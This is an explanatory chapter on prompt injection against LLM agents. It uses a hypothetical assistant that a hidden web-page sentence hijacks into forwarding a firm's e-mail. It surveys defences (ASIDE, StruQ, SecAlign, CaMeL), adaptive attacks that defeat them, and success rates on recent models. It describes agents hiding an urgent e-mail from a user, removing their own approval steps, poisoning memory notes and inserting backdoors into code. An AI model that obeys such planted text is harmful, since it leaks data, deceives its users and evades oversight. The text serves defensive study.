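Zverev and colleagues measured how well Llama 3.1 8B separates instructions from data internally. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that is usually strongly active for instructions and weakly active for other text. They planted instructions in text that both special tokens and the prompt marked as data. In a version of the model with ordinary embeddings, the direction was active on 12% of the data tokens and 39% of the tokens in the planted instructions.

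### A web page that contains an instruction

An employee asks Assistant-7B to summarise a supplier's web page. The assistant has one tool that fetches pages and another that forwards e-mails. An attacker has added a sentence to the page, in white letters on a white background, asking for the firm's latest e-mail to go to an outside address. Once the assistant has fetched the page, its input has four parts:

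| Part of the input | Author | What the firm wants the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The firm | Follow it |
| Request for a summary | The employee | Follow it |
| Visible text of the page | The supplier | Summarise it |
| Hidden sentence | The attacker | Not act on it |

The engine does not enforce the last column. The next token could begin a summary or a call to the forwarding tool. The hidden sentence raises the probability of the tool call, and the model's training to respect roles lowers it. If the sampler picks the tool call, the application forwards the e-mail using the firm's own account. The model can then write an accurate summary, so the employee sees nothing wrong.

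*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that stay hidden in this way. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. A fake marketing e-mail makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its report. The application may keep a log of the tool calls, but few users will read a long log after an ordinary-looking answer.

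### How far a model resembles an interpreter

An interpreter reads symbols and acts on them, and Assistant-7B fits that description. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that for one particular transformer the resemblance is exact. There is a fixed transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a prompt π that works for every input x:

readout(Γ(π · x)) = φ(x)

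Here π · x is the prompt followed by the encoded input, Γ(π · x) is everything the transformer generates before it stops, and readout extracts the answer from that text.

The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a digit, jumps to another instruction if the current digit has a certain value, or halts. Leaving aside how the proof encodes inputs, this program inverts one digit:

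| Number | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | If the digit is 1, go to 3 |
| 1 | Write 1 |
| 2 | If the digit is 1, go to 4 |
| 3 | Write 0 |
| 4 | Halt |

If the digit is 0, the machine carries out instructions 0, 1, 2 and 4 and leaves a 1. If the digit is 1, it carries out 0, 3 and 4 and leaves a 0. The transformer records each step in the text it generates and uses that record to work out what is on the tapes. A different prompt makes the same weights compute a different function.

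Qiu and colleagues constructed this transformer for the proof and did not train it on text. It needs exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions, and room to write out more steps for longer computations. Giannou and colleagues also constructed their looped transformer, but it needed an outside loop to feed its output back in, whereas Qiu and colleagues' transformer uses ordinary text generation. Neither result shows that an attacker could program Assistant-7B with the same precision.

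A trained model is a much less reliable interpreter than Python, which runs a valid statement the same way every time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, some of them failed. A trained model also has no grammar that separates instructions from other text. A scanner for pickle files can at least list the opcodes that import functions, but a filter for prompt injections can't rely on syntax, because an injection can be a polite request or a fake company policy.

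### Why databases can enforce the boundary

Programmers faced a similar problem with databases. A website may build a query in the language SQL by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor typed SQL commands, the database may run them. This is SQL injection, and the standard fix is a parameterised query, such as:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?`

The database parses this text first, which determines what the query will do. It then uses the visitor's input only as a value in place of the question mark, so if a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that name. W^X also enforces a boundary whatever the data contains, because the processor will not execute a writable page.

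In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database treats instructions and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

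This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof about all possible ones. A database can also look up a name without understanding it, whereas an assistant can't summarise a page unless the page's meaning affects what it writes. Even with a perfect boundary between instructions and data, the page's author would therefore influence the summary.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. If the confusion can't be prevented, the developer has to limit what the deputy can do. He recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule would make Assistant-7B safer but less useful. It could draft a reply to a stranger's e-mail but couldn't forward the firm's correspondence, since the firm wouldn't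 let a stranger do that.

He also recommends logging tool calls, because attackers often need several attempts and the failed ones may give them away.

### Teaching a model the difference

Some developers try to create the missing boundary through training. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which a model learns to prioritise some inputs over others, with plain data at the bottom. StruQ, by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, marks instructions and data as separate blocks and fine-tunes the model on examples with injections in the data. SecAlign, by an overlapping team, uses preference training to teach the model to favour answers to the user's request over answers to the injection. These methods change how likely a model is to follow an injection, but none makes it impossible.

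ASIDE, the method that Zverev and colleagues propose, also changes the model's architecture. The application labels each token as instruction or data according to where it came from, and the engine rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It does this for two numbers at a time:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

ASIDE rotates the embeddings of tokens in documents but not those in instructions. For example, a token with the embedding (0.3, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1) in an instruction becomes (−0.5, 0.3, −0.1, −0.2) in a document. The model learns to use this difference during ordinary fine-tuning. ASIDE resembles a parameterised query in that the application assigns the document's label, and nothing written in the document can change it. But the model still has to learn what the rotation means, and no mechanism stops rotated tokens from affecting a tool call.

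Zverev and colleagues tested the method on six models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, without training them on any attacks. On one set of indirect injections in ordinary text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, and ASIDE made no difference or did slightly worse in a few combinations of model and test. The model followed planted instructions almost twice as often when they were given unrotated embeddings, which is good evidence that the rotation itself helped. The experiments covered only single exchanges, whereas an agent may read many documents in one conversation.

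### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks may only mean that the attacks are old. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adjust to each one. Ten of the defences targeted prompt injection, and the other two mainly targeted jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves.

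Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes candidate injections, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The results for some of the defences against prompt injection were as follows:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
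| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

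Meta SecAlign, a complete model with SecAlign built in, had a reported attack success rate of only 2% on a standard benchmark. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario. On some of these scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These attackers were unusually strong because they had plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see how confident the detector was in each verdict. The StruQ test was also easier than hijacking an agent, since the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. The figures show that the defences can fail, but they don't measure how often they would fail against an ordinary criminal.

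In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic attacker, who sees only whether an injection worked and uses a language model to improve it over six rounds. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. When the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.6% succeeded. The protection a filter provides may therefore depend heavily on the agent's model.

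### Results for recent models

Dziemian and colleagues held a public competition to attack 13 models, most of them released in 2025. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an injection, which a real attacker usually can't do.

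Even 0.5% may be too high for an assistant that reads e-mail from anyone. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker who sent 200 e-mails would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others. Participants never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. But the attacks that succeeded against it also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so one effective injection can threaten many products.

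Newer models aren't always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, reports that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. An injection can evidently disrupt an agent's work even without taking control of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same 8.4% rate as GPT-5-Nano, but the share of users' tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

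Attack success rates depend on the choice of tasks as much as the choice of model. In one part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which includes work on legal filings, indirect attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a recent model that resisted every attack in a selection from an existing benchmark, but 17.5% of attacks succeeded on a small set of newly generated cases. The models named here predate GPT-6 Astra, so the figures may not apply to the newest systems.

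### A boundary outside the model

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, limits what can happen if a model is fooled. As Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, it uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the documents, and writes a short Python program that specifies which tools to call. The quarantined model reads the documents but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

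Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the supplier's page and wants it sent to Dana, the firm's buyer. The privileged model writes this plan before anyone fetches the page:

| Step | Result | Recorded origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page | `page` | Supplier's website |
| Have the quarantined model summarise `page` | `summary` | Supplier's website |
| Send `summary` to Dana | An e-mail | Text from the website, recipient from the employee |

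The hidden sentence is in `page`, so only the quarantined model reads it. That model may follow it and write something other than a summary, but it can't forward an e-mail, and the plan has no step for forwarding one. CaMeL thus applies control-flow integrity to tool calls. Text from the page can influence which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a branch.

The attacker can still corrupt the data that passes through the plan, so Dana might receive a false summary. If the plan took the recipient's address from the page, the attacker could also choose who receives the e-mail. CaMeL therefore checks a security policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to an address that came from a website, and the interpreter can enforce this because it tracks the origin of both values. However, the firm has to write suitable policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL*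 (2025) adds that Python is awkward for such plans because features such as exceptions make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow.

### What CaMeL costs

Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 34.7% to 0.3%. But the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack fell from 63.2% to 28.1%. CaMeL caused the largest such drop of any defence on four of the five models tested. *ToolFence* (2026) also found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

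*The Devil is in the Context* reports similar figures. CaMeL let through 2.5% of the new attacks and completed 27.5% of the tasks, while a filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% and completed 90%. Many firms would prefer PromptArmor based on those numbers, but an attacker who adapted to it might succeed much more often, as happened with PIGuard.

Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from its design. The privileged model has to plan every tool call before it knows what the documents contain, so CaMeL can protect only tasks whose control flow can be fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave unspecified. A request to change an address to a stated new one specifies everything. A request to pay the bill in a file doesn't specify the amount or recipient, but CaMeL can still plan for it. If the user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, however,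 the plan depends on the list, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read.

Such open requests are also the most dangerous when the agent has no defence. On GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, compared with 43.3% where the request specified everything. An attacker only has to add an item to the list, and it can look just like the user's own items. The firm could have an employee read the list and approve each new plan, but that would make the agent less convenient.

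Other designs reduce task completion less. ROPE, which several of the same researchers developed, allows a sensitive tool call only if its important arguments can be traced to the user. It lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points in the main tests, but let more attacks through than CaMeL did.

CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL, without additional policies. The coordinator correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but included it in the written request it sent to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and added a step to its plan that e-mailed the applicants' details to an attacker.

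The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with the fix, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 12.9% without CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% is tiny, but the applicant attack shows that the original guarantee had a gap. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models, so CaMeL may also reduce task completion less as models get better at writing plans.

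### When an injection outlasts the conversation

An injection normally disappears when the conversation ends, because it hasn't changed the weights and the next conversation starts with a new sequence of tokens. But the injection can persist if the agent writes to something that it or another program will read later.

Many assistants save notes about users and earlier tasks. Suppose an attacker's e-mail causes Assistant-7B to save a note stating that an outside address belongs to the firm's accountant. The application adds saved notes to the start of every new conversation, perhaps inside the system message, so the attacker's text now appears to come from the operator. Deleting the e-mail won't remove the note, because the note is stored separately.

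Access to configuration files is more dangerous, because they control how ordinary software behaves. If the agent can edit the list of tools that don't require approval, one successful injection can remove the approval step that would have stopped the next. If it can write to its own model files, the attacker can use the methods that otherwise require control of a download. For example, text in an e-mail could make the agent replace the chat template with one that adds a hidden instruction to every request, or add a Python module that runs on the firm's server when the model next loads.

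Coding agents already have this kind of access to other people's software. In one scenario by Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an agent to fix a bug, but an injection directs the agent to insert a backdoor into the program instead. Attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, a lower rate than for agents with other tools. Each attempt lasted only one turn, so the study didn't measure how long such changes survive. But a backdoor keeps working after the agent has stopped, and it exposes anyone who runs the program.

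The firm can protect the model and configuration files by running the assistant under an account that can't write to them. It can also verify the model's signature at each load, which would reveal an altered template. Neither measure works for the assistant's notes, which have to change to be useful. The application should therefore store the origin of each note and keep notes that came from e-mails out of the system message. A system like CaMeL can use the stored origins to treat such notes as untrusted data in later conversations, and the firm can use them to find and delete every note that came from a malicious e-mail.
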